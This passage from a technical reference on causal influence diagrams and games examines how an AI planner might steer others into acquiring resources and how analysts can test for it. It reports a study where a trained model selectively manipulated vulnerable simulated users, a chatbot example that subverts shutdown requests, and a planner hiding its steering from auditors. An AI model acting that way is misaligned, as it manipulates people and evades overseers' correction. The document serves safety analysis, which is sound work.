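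The construction is necessary because an open path shows only that an observation may help to predict utility, and better prediction need not change the best decision. If a fast office network raised the chance of success by 0.05 whatever the contractor did, a planner that saw the network speed could predict success more accurately. It would still prefer urging by the same 0.16 for any contractor with a credit line. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted proof from 1999 has this gap.

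When an agent makes several decisions, deleting one useless link can expose another, so the analyst must keep deleting them until none remain. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) notes that the order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Its criterion applies to diagrams in which, as Carey explains, the agent may forget earlier information only if it no longer needs it.

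### Choosing whom to steer

The credit-line example has a response incentive on the credit line and an instrumental control incentive on the servers. The latter means that the message's effect through the servers matters to the planner's expected utility. This control incentive depends on what the planner has observed. With the plain message as the baseline, the planner gains 0.21 through the servers of a contractor with a credit line, as in version A. A contractor without a credit line has no servers after either message, so the planner gains nothing through them. The planner urges exactly those contractors whose rentals can benefit it. Together, the two incentives are evidence that its policy selects whom to steer, assuming that contractors do not hide their credit lines to be left alone.

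In a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both a response incentive and a control incentive. A response incentive requires a directed path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive requires one from the decision to the variable, so having both would create a loop, which the diagram can't contain. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class can have a response incentive, and attendance can have a control incentive. Student illness has neither, because the lecturer can't know about it in advance or influence it. An analyst looking for indirect resource acquisition therefore needs two variables, one for something about the other party that precedes the decision, such as its budget, access or willingness, and one for something the party acquires afterwards.

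Neither incentive implies the other, as three small graphs show. Each also has an arrow from the message to its cost.

| Arrows in the graph | Admits a response incentive on the credit line | Admits an ICI on the servers |
|---|---|---|
| credit line → servers; message → servers → success | no | yes |
| credit line → message, servers and success; message → servers and success | yes | no |
| credit line → message and servers; message → servers → success | yes | yes |

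In the first graph, the planner cannot see the credit line, so it steers without selecting whom to urge. The second graph describes version B with credit lines added. Suppose that urging makes contractors with a credit line work more carefully, exactly as in version B. Contractors without one are too short of staff to respond, so they succeed with probability 0.60 after either message. The servers follow the same renting rule as in the third graph but have no effect on the task. All four expected utilities then match the table above. The planner urges the same contractors, the same contractors rent servers, and the observation is again worth 0.025. But this planner gains nothing through the servers, so we cannot conclude from its selective urging that the servers make urging worthwhile.

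Finding both incentives can also mislead when one decision combines several choices. Suppose every contractor can rent servers, and the planner's message also sets the payment terms. The planner might urge every contractor to rent and use the credit line only to decide whether to pay in advance. Both incentives are then present, but the planner does not select whom to urge. The analyst can detect this by computing the gain through the servers separately for each circumstance the agent observes. In the original example, only contractors with a credit line provide this gain, but here it would be similar for both groups.

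Experiments with language models have produced selective behaviour of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Some users approved when the model encouraged their harmful wishes, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Its input included the hints but not the trait itself, so it responded to an unobserved variable through an observed one. As with the planner in a market where credit lines are rare, an evaluation that averages over all users would barely register the change. The model was gaining approval, though, and the experiment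 does not test whether a model would learn to gain resources in the same way.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested responses more directly, with 15 models acting as companies' customer assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended without any sales goal, then instructed it to promote the other option. The customer messages came in pairs that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Changing that sentence while keeping the model fixed is an intervention on something the model observes.

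Among the nine open-source models, a plainly worded instruction raised the share of replies that steered the customer towards the goal from 13.9% to 54.1%. It also made the models more likely to use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who said they were short of money than for those who said they were not. It was 3.4 points smaller for customers who said they knew little about the subject than for those who claimed some knowledge, so the models responded to that circumstance too. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

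These results show that particular models respond to what customers say about themselves, but not that every optimal policy would. The researchers judged the wording of replies and did not observe what customers then chose. They also supplied the goal, so the results are evidence about how models select whom to pressure once given a reason to pressure someone.

### Responses that designers want

Designers often want a response incentive. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches off when asked. An analyst should worry if the minimal reduction has no path from a stop command or spending cap to the decision, because some optimal policy would ignore that command or cap.

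Even when there is a path, the criterion covers only whether the agent responds, and the response may be the wrong one. Carey's thesis describes a chatbot whose user may ask it to shut down. One possible policy manipulates the user into requesting the reverse of what they would otherwise have requested, then does the opposite of the request. The chatbot then responds to every request without obeying any of them, although in Carey's toy model the two reversals cancel out and the user still gets the preferred outcome. Carey's stricter definition of obedience requires the system to shut down with probability 1 if we intervene to make the user request a shutdown.

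Selective restraint is just as hard to interpret. A planner whose operator had told it never to press contractors who cannot borrow would be protecting people when it responded to the credit line. It could send exactly the same messages as the planner in the credit-line example, whose response merely saves it 0.05 per message.

A spending cap can even produce the behaviour that its designer fears. In another invented variant of version A, without credit lines, the planner may rent ten servers itself unless a cap forbids it, and renting lowers its utility by 0.02. Without the cap, it rents the servers, sends the contractor a plain message and gets 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. With the cap, an attempt to rent would fail, so the planner does best by urging the contractor, which yields 0.79. The only optimal policy responds to the cap and keeps to it by passing the demand on to the contractor, whose expected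 holdings rise from one server to eight.

A planner that responded to the cap by using fewer servers could have the same graph. Everitt and colleagues leave a more detailed account of appropriate responses to future work, so for now the analyst has to work out which decision the agent switches to when the cap applies and how that decision affects everyone else's holdings.

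## What changes when the other party has goals of its own?

So far the contractor has followed a fixed rule. One type rents ten servers whenever the planner urges it to, and nothing in the model explains why. Real contractors pay for what they rent and expect to earn the money back, so their reaction to a message depends on what they stand to gain. They may also react differently once they learn that the planner has changed its behavior.

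### Diagrams with several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has the same types of node as a single-agent diagram (chance, decision and utility), but each decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Koller and Milch introduced these diagrams in 2001 as a compact way to write down and solve games. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram and its probabilities determine how likely each outcome is, and therefore each agent's expected utility.

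The best policy for one agent now depends on the policies of the others. The standard approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, though a game can have several such equilibria.

The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams need not represent causes. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) require that they do, and call the resulting model a causal game. A causal game with deterministic functions and independent background factors is a structural causal game, the multi-agent counterpart of the SCIM.

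Once we model the rental as the contractor's own decision, with a utility node for its profit, we have to explain why one type of contractor rents only if urged. The contractor has no reason to treat an urging message differently from a plain one unless the urging changes its profit or tells it something useful.

### Four reasons to care about a choice

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what must be true of a MAID for an agent to care which option it picks. They found four patterns of paths, called reasoning patterns. The descriptions below follow the path tests in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012). The contractor examples and their numbers were invented for this reference.

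In a **direct effect**, a directed path runs from the agent's decision to its own utility without passing through anyone else's decision. If the contractor's ordering software rents servers automatically when a large job arrives, the planner can cause the rental by submitting a large job. Every earlier example is a direct effect, because the contractor's rule was part of the environment.

In **manipulation**, the planner's decision influences the contractor's decision, which in turn influences the planner's utility. The planner's decision also affects the contractor's utility through a path that doesn't include the contractor's decision. The term includes ordinary payment and doesn't imply deceit. Suppose renting costs the contractor 0.10 and the planner can promise 0.15 if the servers are ready. The contractor rents and keeps 0.05. With the success rates of version A, the planner gets 0.9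 − 0.15 = 0.75 instead of 0.60.

**Signalling.** Again, a directed path runs from the planner's decision through the contractor's decision to the planner's utility. In addition, a fact upstream of the planner's decision matters to both agents, and the contractor cannot learn it from its other observations. Suppose 40% of workloads are heavy. Renting servers costs the contractor 1 and brings in 2 if the workload is heavy and nothing if it is light, so an uninformed contractor would lose 0.2 on average and doesn't rent. The planner knows the workload, and the servers help its task when the workload is heavy but hinder it when the workload is light, so it has reason to report truthfully. A contractor that believes the reports rents for the heavy workloads, so it rents four servers on average instead of none.

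If the servers helped the planner equally under any workload, the pattern would not appear. The planner would want to report a heavy workload every time, and a contractor that understood this would learn nothing from the report.

In **revealing or denying**, the planner controls what the contractor can find out, but need not know the fact itself. On the path from the planner's decision to the contractor's utility, two arrows meet at something the contractor observes, as in access decision → forecast shown ← workload → contractor's profit. The rater's leniency in the earlier rating example had the same position in the graph. As before, the contractor's decision must also affect the planner's utility.

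Suppose the planner can show the contractor an accurate forecast of the workload. If 40% of workloads are heavy, showing the forecast raises the average rental from zero to four servers. If 60% are heavy, an uninformed contractor always rents because it still expects a profit, whereas an informed one rents only for the heavy workloads. Withholding the forecast then raises the average rental from six servers to ten and lowers the contractor's expected profit from 0.6 to 0.2. A planner that benefits from more servers whatever the workload would therefore withhold it. Because the planner gets the extra servers by withholding information, an auditor who read its messages would find no request for them.

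### What the theorem covers

In this literature, an agent "cares" about a decision if two of its options give different expected utilities for at least one thing the agent might observe. Pfeffer and Gal prove that when an agent cares, at least one of the four patterns holds. They also prove that when a pattern holds, some choice of numbers for the MAID makes the agent care. The patterns can therefore rule out a motive but not establish one, as with the single-agent criterion for an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

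The first half of the theorem assumes that all agents use *well-distinguishing* strategies, in which an agent never varies its choice based on information that makes no difference to its utility. Every MAID still has at least one Nash equilibrium under this assumption.

Assuming that players are well-distinguishing can, however, exclude the equilibrium in which the steering happens. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives the example of a card game. One player sees a card that is equally likely to be high, medium or low, and tells a second player what it is, truthfully or not. The second player wins money for guessing the card correctly, while the first earns most if the guess is "high", whatever the card. Since the card doesn't affect the first player's earnings, a well-distinguishing second player ignores the report. In another equilibrium, the first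 player always reports a high card and the second always believes it. The second player loses nothing, because any guess is right a third of the time, and the first earns nearly twice as much as when the report is ignored.

The same can happen with servers. If exactly half of the workloads are heavy, an uninformed contractor breaks even by renting. Suppose the planner knows nothing about the workload but can advise "rent" or "don't rent" without penalty. None of the four patterns holds for this message. But a contractor that always follows the advice does as well as one that ignores it, and a planner that wants servers will then always advise renting. Antos and Pfeffer say it is unclear whether people in general act only on observations that affect their utility or also heed otherwise irrelevant signals. So when the contractors are people, the absence of the patterns is less reassuring than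 the theorem suggests.

### Finding the patterns automatically

The algorithm in Antos and Pfeffer first assumes that every decision matters, then checks each one for the four patterns. If a decision has none of them, the algorithm replaces it with a chance node that picks among the options at random, and deletes the arrows leading into it. It then uses d-separation, the test for blocked paths described earlier, to remove arrows that bring useless information to the remaining decisions. These deletions can break a path that another decision's pattern relied on, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. The order does not affect the final graph.

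The search's running time grows as D²N²E at worst, where D is the number of decisions, N the number of nodes and E the number of arrows. No known method for computing a Nash equilibrium has a comparable guarantee, so an analyst can reasonably run the search first.

With a small change, the algorithm lists all the patterns in a game instead of stopping at the first. Antos and Pfeffer try this on a game in which a principal twice offers a price for a task, and an agent of good or bad type decides how hard to work. Several of the patterns concern what one side can get out of the other:

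- The principal manipulates the agent through the price, since a higher price makes effort more attractive.
- The agent manipulates the principal by working hard in the first round to earn a better offer in the second, even if it is of the bad type.
- The principal can use its first offer to learn the agent's type. A very generous offer would draw effort from both types and reveal little, so a moderate one may be worth more.

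For indirect resource acquisition, such a list gives only candidate routes, and the analyst still has to pick out those that run through something the other party acquires. In version A with a goal-directed contractor, for example, the planner's message has a direct effect only because urging carries a penalty of 0.05. The algorithm also doesn't quantify the patterns, and because it ignores the numbers in the model, it can list a signal that the sender would never vary.

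### An award that comes after the purchase

A second invented example shows how the single-agent test can miss steering. Two contractors each decide whether to buy equipment for 2, without seeing the other's choice. The planner then sees who has the equipment and awards one contractor a contract, which is worth 5 to the winner. The planner gets 10 if the winner has the equipment and 6 if not.

Suppose the planner favours an equipped contractor and draws lots if both or neither have bought. Each contractor's profit is:

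| | The other has not bought | The other has bought |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Don't buy | 2.5 | 0 |

Buying is better in both columns, so both contractors buy. Each expects a profit of 0.5, and the planner gets 10.

If the planner always draws lots, each contractor has an even chance of winning whether or not it buys equipment, so buying yields 0.5 and not buying yields 2.5. Neither contractor buys, and the planner gets 6. Favouring equipped contractors instead gives the planner 4 more and leads both contractors to buy equipment, which leaves each of them 2 worse off.

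Under the single-agent criterion, there is no ICI here. The contractors buy equipment before the planner awards the contract, so no path of arrows leads from the award to the equipment. Choosing the other contractor would not have changed who owned what. There is a response incentive, because the planner's choice depends on who is equipped. In the credit-line example, a response helped the planner identify whom to steer, but here the contractors buy equipment because they expect the planner to respond to it.

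The four reasoning patterns don't fill the gap. The award has only a direct effect on the planner's utility. Each contractor's purchase fits the manipulation pattern: it influences the award, the award influences the contractor's profit, and the purchase affects the planner's utility even if the award stays the same. The algorithm would therefore list the contractors as manipulating the planner. This is correct, since they buy in order to win, but it leaves out the planner's award rule, without which they would not have made the purchases.

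### Arrows between decision rules

Hammond and colleagues extend the original diagram into a *mechanised graph*, in which every node gets a new parent that represents how its value is determined. This parent holds the decision rule for a decision node, the probabilities for a chance node, and the payoffs for a utility node. Further arrows into the decision-rule nodes show what each rule depends on.

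In the award example, arrows run from the planner's award rule to both purchase rules, because a contractor can't tell whether buying pays without knowing or guessing how the planner will choose. Another arrow runs from the planner's payoffs to its award rule. The chain from payoffs to award rule to purchase rules to equipment represents the influence that the original diagram omits. It creates no loop in time, because a rule can exist before anyone applies it.

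The analyst can find these arrows from the original graph. Hammond and colleagues prove a criterion for agents that play best responses to one another. Under this criterion, a rule can matter to an agent's decision in two ways. It may carry information about the utility nodes downstream of that decision, even given the decision and what the agent observes, or it may affect how likely the agent is to make each observation. The award rule meets the first condition for each contractor, since it affects who wins after the purchases.

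The second test matters in the other direction, from the purchase rules to the award rule. The purchase rules affect what the planner sees, and a policy in a Nash equilibrium has to be good only in situations that arise. If nobody buys, both candidates are unequipped, so a planner that always draws lots loses nothing. "Always draw lots, nobody buys" is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. The planner would do better to choose an equipped contractor over an unequipped one, but in this equilibrium it never faces that choice. *Subgame perfect* equilibria exclude such cases by requiring best responses in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. Under this requirement, the arrows from the purchase rules to the award rule disappear, and the planner must favour a contractor if it is the only one that has bought.

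Even then, a detail that the planner doesn't care about can change how much others acquire. When both contractors are equipped, or neither is, the planner does equally well by drawing lots or always choosing the first contractor. But if both contractors know that the first always wins ties, the only equilibrium is for the first to buy equipment with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. On average, they then acquire one set, instead of the two they acquire when the planner draws lots.

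### Changes that the others know about

The additional arrows let an analyst distinguish two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy* intervention changes something after all agents have chosen their policies, so no policy changes in response. A *pre-policy* intervention changes it before they choose and with their knowledge, so they can adapt.

| | Contractors who buy | Planner's utility |
|---|---|---|
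| Planner favours the equipped, as contractors expect | 2 | 10 |
| Planner secretly draws lots instead (post-policy) | 2 | 10 |
| Planner is known to draw lots (pre-policy) | 0 | 6 |

An experiment that altered the planner's awards without telling the contractors would therefore find no effect on equipment. A test on logged data that replaced each award but kept the purchases as they were would also find no effect. To detect the steering, the experimenter has to change the award rule and give the contractors time to learn about it.

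In an example from Hammond and colleagues, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the other party has information about it. A worker may go to university before applying to a firm, whose automated hiring system receives only one fact about each applicant, whether they have a degree. Hard-working and lazy workers are equally common, and studying reduces a lazy worker's utility more. If someone forces the worker to study and the system has no information about this, its hiring rule stays the same. The worker's expected utility may then be as high as 3.5 or as low as −1.5, depending on which equilibrium they were in. If a publicly known lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working. The system's best rule is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25.

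A larger example uses figures from the UK home insurance market, where the regulator had proposed to stop firms from charging new and existing customers different prices and expected customers to be better off. In a simplified model with two firms, Hammond and colleagues find that each firm initially charges new customers £206, which only covers its costs, and existing customers £244. Once the firms know of the ban, one charges all its customers £288 and the other charges £250. The average customer's benefit falls from £52 to about £23, because many customers never switch and the firms earn more by charging them higher prices than by competing for the rest. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, the benefit rises to £72. The researchers stress that the model leaves out a lot, but it shows why an analyst cannot assume that the firms' pricing rules will stay the same when predicting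 where the money goes.

### Treating the rule as an earlier decision

One repair is to redraw the award example so that the planner first chooses its rule and the contractors then buy equipment. A directed path now runs from the rule through the equipment to the planner's utility, so the single-agent test works again. The planner's best rule is to favour equipped contractors, which yields 10. If the equipment were instead what it would have been under drawing lots, nobody would have any and the planner would get 6, so there is an ICI on the equipment. With drawing lots as the baseline, the planner gains 4 through the equipment, and the contractors acquire two more sets.

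The redrawn diagram, however, is correct only if the purchases respond to the rule the planner actually uses. They do if the planner publishes its rule and keeps to it, or if contractors learn the rule from past awards. But contractors may instead infer the rule from the planner's objective. They know that an equipped winner is worth more to the planner, so they expect it to favor equipped contractors. If the planner secretly switched to drawing lots, their purchases would not change. The purchases would depend on the objective the designers gave the planner, as the contractors understand it, and the new arrow from the rule to the purchases would be wrong.

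The diagram also lets the planner commit to a rule. Suppose the equipment in the example costs 3 instead, and the planner favours equipped contractors and otherwise draws lots. If one contractor hasn't bought the equipment, the other gets 2 from buying and 2.5 from not buying. If one has bought it, the other gets −0.5 from buying and 0 from not buying. So neither buys, and the planner gets 6.

A planner that could commit itself in advance would do better by announcing that it will award no contract unless at least one contractor has the equipment. A contractor whose rival hasn't bought would then get 2 from buying and nothing otherwise, while a contractor whose rival has bought would still prefer not to buy. There are two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, exactly one contractor buys and the planner gets 10. But if neither bought, the planner would get 6 from awarding the contract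 anyway and nothing from withholding it. Unless something holds it to its announcement, it would award the contract, and contractors who foresee this won't buy. If we modelled the rule as an earlier decision, we would predict a purchase that a planner that can't commit itself cannot bring about.

How the planner learned its award rule also matters. Training might score it only on individual awards, with the contractors' equipment already in place. The planner would then learn to favour equipped contractors because they do better work, without ever comparing rules by what they lead contractors to buy. Contractors would still buy equipment because of the rule, and the planner would still benefit. An operator worried about what others acquire should therefore count this case as indirect resource acquisition. To find out whether training rewarded the planner *for* causing the purchases, the operator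 needs to check whether it ever trained with contractors who adapted.

### Two parts of one system

The gap also appears inside a single AI system. Actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning, divides the learner into two parts. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates how much reward the action will bring. Training adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly, and adjusts the critic until its estimates match the actual rewards.

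Suppose the planner in version A works like this. The actor picks a plain or an urging message, and the critic sees the message and gives its estimate before the contractor reacts. We can draw the two parts as separate agents:

| Part | Decision | Utility | Why it has no ICI on the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | message | the critic's estimate | the servers don't affect the estimate |
| Critic | estimate | accuracy of the estimate | the estimate doesn't affect the servers |

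Neither the actor nor the critic has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the servers, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. Training still produces a planner that sends the urging message. A well-trained critic estimates 0.79 for that message and 0.63 for the plain one, and the actor picks the higher. If contractors began to ignore messages, the value of urging would fall to 0.58. With further training, the critic's estimate would fall to match, and the actor would switch to the plain message. The mechanised graph has an arrow from the contractor's renting rule to the critic's rule, and another from the critic's rule to the actor's. If we redraw the planner as one agent whose utility is success minus the cost of the message, the ICI of version A returns, with the same difference of 0.21.

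When other agents are present, a missing path rules out an influence only if no other decision rule adapts to the change the analyst is considering. Both examples break this condition, because the contractors' purchase rules adapt to the award rule and the actor's rule adapts to the critic's. If the condition holds, for instance because the other parties never learn of the change, the analyst can treat their decisions as chance nodes and apply the criterion as before.

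Treating two parties as one agent can also make an effect disappear. Suppose the two contractors in the original award example, where equipment costs 2, share their profits and decide together. If neither buys equipment, they are sure to win the contract and make 5. If one buys, they make 3, and if both buy, they make 1. They therefore buy nothing, and the planner that favours equipped contractors gets 6. Its rule gets the contractors to buy in the original example because they are rivals. The planner could still get the pair to buy by making a binding announcement that it will award no contract without equipment. One purchase would then earn them 3 instead of nothing.

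An analyst who draws two agents in the diagram predicts two sets of equipment, while an analyst who draws one predicts none. What contractors do after an award rule changes is therefore evidence about which diagram is right. Procedures for finding agents in data also exist, but they rely on assumptions too. Hammond and colleagues suggest extending their framework to coalitions of agents, in connection with blame and intention.

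### When beliefs differ

The calculations above assume that everyone knows the game, including everyone's payoffs. Hammond and colleagues also make this assumption and note that relaxing it adds complications. In the award example, the contractors' purchases depend entirely on the rule they expect. If they expect the planner to favour equipped contractors but it draws lots, both buy and the planner gets 10. If they expect lots, neither buys, and the planner gets 6 under either rule.

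This gives the planner a reason to influence what contractors expect. It might announce that equipment counts toward selection, or publish only the past awards that went to equipped firms. Both are decisions made before the purchases, so an analyst should draw them as separate nodes. The planner can use them to lead contractors to buy equipment even if equipment plays no part in its final choice.

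Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, extend the four patterns to games in which players have private information and may disagree about how likely each situation is. They show that at least one pattern applies to every decision an agent has reason to deliberate over. In their example, members of an intelligence agency pass reports up to their superiors, and two of them may be confederates who want to subvert the agency. Members whose decisions fit manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying are better placed to subvert it, and the patterns indicate which reports they might falsify. The method does not require exact utilities or all the probabilities. An operator could screen a network of suppliers and AI agents in the same way, to find which parties are in a position to make others buy something, and which others. The result would be a list of parties to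 examine, because being able to steer others is not evidence of having done so.

### Is there a general criterion?

When Hammond and colleagues published in 2023, the work on ICIs and response incentives covered one agent with one decision. They describe the extension to several agents as an important next step and hope that causal games will provide the basis for it. Carey's thesis, a year later, covered several decisions by a single agent. Of the results for several agents described above, the theorem on reasoning patterns concerns whether an agent cares about its own choice, and the criterion for mechanised graphs concerns whether one rule can be relevant to another. Neither gives conditions under which an agent gains by getting someone else to acquire resources.

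The single-agent definition is hard to apply to games partly because it refers to "every optimal policy", and in a game a policy is optimal only relative to what the other agents do. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in *any* outcome that is rational for all the agents. One could also ask about *every* such outcome. The answers can differ in the award example, where one Nash equilibrium has two sets of equipment and another has none.

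For a particular model with known numbers, an analyst doesn't need a general criterion and can compute the same two quantities as for a single agent: the change in the other parties' holdings and the planner's gain through them. The baseline is a rule, such as drawing lots, and the other parties choose their holdings under each rule knowing that the planner will use it. If their responses allow several equilibria, the answer is a range. When the planner can bind itself to a rule and equipment costs 3, one contractor buys in both of the equilibria without randomisation, but the model doesn't determine which contractor.

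## How can one test whether a trained system acts for the sake of the resources?

The calculations so far describe a planner whose policy is optimal for the diagram's objective. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the contractor's servers shows that the servers' response to the message matters under every optimal policy. But training may produce a planner whose policy isn't optimal, or one that pursues a different goal. It might urge contractors only because urging messages were common in its training data. Or it might have come to value the contractor's servers for their own sake, because they so often accompanied success. Either planner could send exactly the messages that the diagram predicts. To know what a planner will do when circumstances change, an operator has to find out why it sends those messages.

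### Intention as the reason for a choice

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if some other action would serve it equally well if that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the insurance, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that the fire will do so.

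Lawyers call this direct intent. The definition leaves out the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, which the broader notion of indirect intent also covers.

More formally, suppose the agent follows a policy π. In the simplest case, it intends the outcome of a variable X if there is some alternative policy π′ that it could have followed for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with X as it would be under π].

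Both sides use the agent's own model of the world and its own utility, which may differ from the analyst's model and the designers' objective.

In version A, where the servers help with the task, the planner urges the contractor and expects 0.79. If the contractor were guaranteed to rent servers just as it does after urging, a plain message would yield 0.84. The planner would then have no reason to urge, so it intends the rental. In version B, urging makes the contractor work more carefully and the servers have no effect on the task. A plain message yields only 0.63 there, even with the rental guaranteed. The planner would still urge, so it does not intend the rental.

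The intention test removes the urging from the message but keeps the message's effect on the servers. The ICI test did the reverse, which gave 0.58 in version A.

Because the intention test holds the servers at the outcome the planner's own policy produces, it also shows which outcome the planner is after. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot surgeon that performs a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the patient dies, the surgery caused the death, but only survival was a reason to operate. The earlier cases, in which every planner had an ICI on the servers except in version B, now separate:

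| Case | Message sent | Its expected utility | Other message, with the servers as they actually turn out | What the planner intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Urging | 0.79 | 0.84 | the rental |
| Version B | Urging | 0.79 | 0.63 | nothing about the servers |
| Version A, urging costs 0.30 | Plain | 0.63 | 0.33 | nothing about the servers |
| Servers get in the way | Discouraging | 0.82 | 0.87 | that the contractor rents nothing |

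### Minimal sets of outcomes and settings

An agent can have several reasons for a choice, none of them sufficient alone. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her and wants a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list.

The full definition therefore allows the analyst to guarantee a set of outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. The set that removes Alice's reason to give includes all three benefits but not the newsletter, because leaving the newsletter out changes nothing. In version B, if we guarantee both the rental and the task's success as they are under urging, a plain message yields 0.84, which is more than 0.79. But guaranteeing success alone is enough, so the rental is excluded from the set and remains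 unintended.

The definition also specifies the *settings* in which the agent intends an outcome. A setting is one complete assignment of values to the background factors. Version A has nine settings, from three types of contractor and three kinds of task. The guarantee applies only in some of these settings, and again no smaller set may be enough. Here the set needs only the setting in which the contractor rents only if urged and the task needs servers. This setting has probability 0.21, and guaranteeing the rental there raises the value of a plain message from 0.63 to 0.84. When the contractor always rents, the planner therefore doesn't intentionally cause the rental, because it would have happened whatever the planner wrote.

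Minimal sets of settings can also give odd results. Suppose the 30% of tasks that need servers are image jobs (24% of all tasks) and text jobs (6%), which the planner cannot tell apart. Guaranteeing the rental for image jobs alone raises the value of a plain message to 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.798, just above 0.79. The minimal set therefore excludes text jobs, so by the definition the planner intends the rental for image jobs but not for text jobs, although it gains from both in the same way. It is safer to rely on whether the planner intends the rental in *any* setting than on which settings are in the minimal set.

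In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner introduced the idea of guaranteeing an effect and comparing policies. They used it, with minimal sets of variables, to define an intention to *influence* a variable. For an agent to intend a particular outcome, they also required that outcome to be the best for the agent of all those possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues object to this requirement with the example of a recommender that earns more when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't cause this, but suppose it is the best outcome for the recommender. On the older definition, the recommender then intends the user to fall asleep with the app running, but doesn't intend the user to watch the posts it chose to keep their attention. If the guarantee is restricted to minimal sets of settings, the recommender intends the user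 to watch the posts and doesn't intend the user to fall asleep.

### Where intention and control incentives differ

Intention has the same graphical criterion as an ICI. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to a utility node. They also prove that any graph with such a path has some model in which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of X, and this proof resembles the one for ICIs.

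In a particular model, though, an agent can have an ICI without the corresponding intention, as the third row of the table shows. The example with two interchangeable contractors shows intention without an ICI. Either contractor's servers would be enough for the task, and there was no ICI on either contractor's servers alone. But if either contractor were certain to have servers, a plain message would yield 1 instead of the 0.95 from urging. The planner therefore intends each rental, and an analyst who tests for intention one contractor at a time will find it.

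The verdict can also depend on which variables the analyst includes. In the variant where contractors leave their servers idle after a plain message, that message would still yield only 0.60 even if the rental were guaranteed, so the planner doesn't intend the rental, despite the ICI. But the analyst could add a separate node for whether the contractor is willing to put servers to work, which depends only on the message. Guaranteeing both the servers and the willingness would raise the value of a plain message to 0.84, and neither guarantee is enough alone. The planner would then intend both, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

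For trained systems, a more important difference is that the theorem uses the agent's own graph. The designers' diagram for version B has no arrow from the servers to success, which rules out an ICI for the stated objective but does not rule out intention in a planner that has learned to value the servers. That planner's own diagram has an arrow from the servers to its utility. The designers' diagram also does not rule out intention in a misinformed planner that faces version B but has learned a model like version A. This planner urges in order to bring about a rental, even though the rental does not help with its task.

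The definition also covers a planner that urges out of habit. If urging carries a penalty of 0.30, it yields 0.54 in version A, while a plain message yields 0.63. A planner that urges anyway is choosing the option that is worse by its own measure. Because the plain message is already better without any outcomes being guaranteed, the smallest sufficient set of outcomes is empty. The planner therefore intends nothing by urging, even though the contractor still rents seven more servers on average.

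### Testing behaviour by fixing the outcome

An analyst usually can't read a trained system's utility or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They treat the system as a *policy oracle*, a map from each intervention on its environment to the policy it then adopts. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in advance. As in the first definition, the sets of outcomes and settings must be minimal.

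We could tell the planner that the contractor will have the servers whatever message it receives. A planner that urges the contractor in order to secure the servers should then switch to a plain message, while one that wants careful work should keep urging. The planner has to know about the guarantee before it writes, which makes this a pre-policy intervention in the terms used for games above. If we gave the contractor the servers secretly, the planner's message wouldn't change, so we would learn nothing about its intention.

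The paper proves that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention, and if it chooses its original policy over the alternative only when the original is strictly better. The second assumption matters for software, which often loses almost no utility by sending a message. If urging carried no penalty in version A, the planner would get 0.84 by urging, and it would get the same 0.84 from either message once the rental was guaranteed. It might then keep urging, and the test would miss its intention. An experimenter can avoid this by attaching a small utility penalty to urging.

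A guarantee can also cover too many contractors. The definition fixes the servers as they would be under the planner's own policy, so contractors that never rent still have none. An experimenter will find it easier to promise servers to every contractor. This leads to the same conclusion in version A, where a plain message would then yield 0.90 and urging 0.85, but it can mislead in other cases.

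In another variant invented for this reference, contractors rent servers with probability 0.1 regardless of the messages they receive, but they always work more carefully after urging. As before, 60% of tasks succeed in any case. Another 30% succeed if the contractor has servers or works carefully.

| | Plain message | Urging message |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Servers as they would be after urging | 0.63 | 0.85 |
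| Servers for every contractor | 0.90 | 0.85 |

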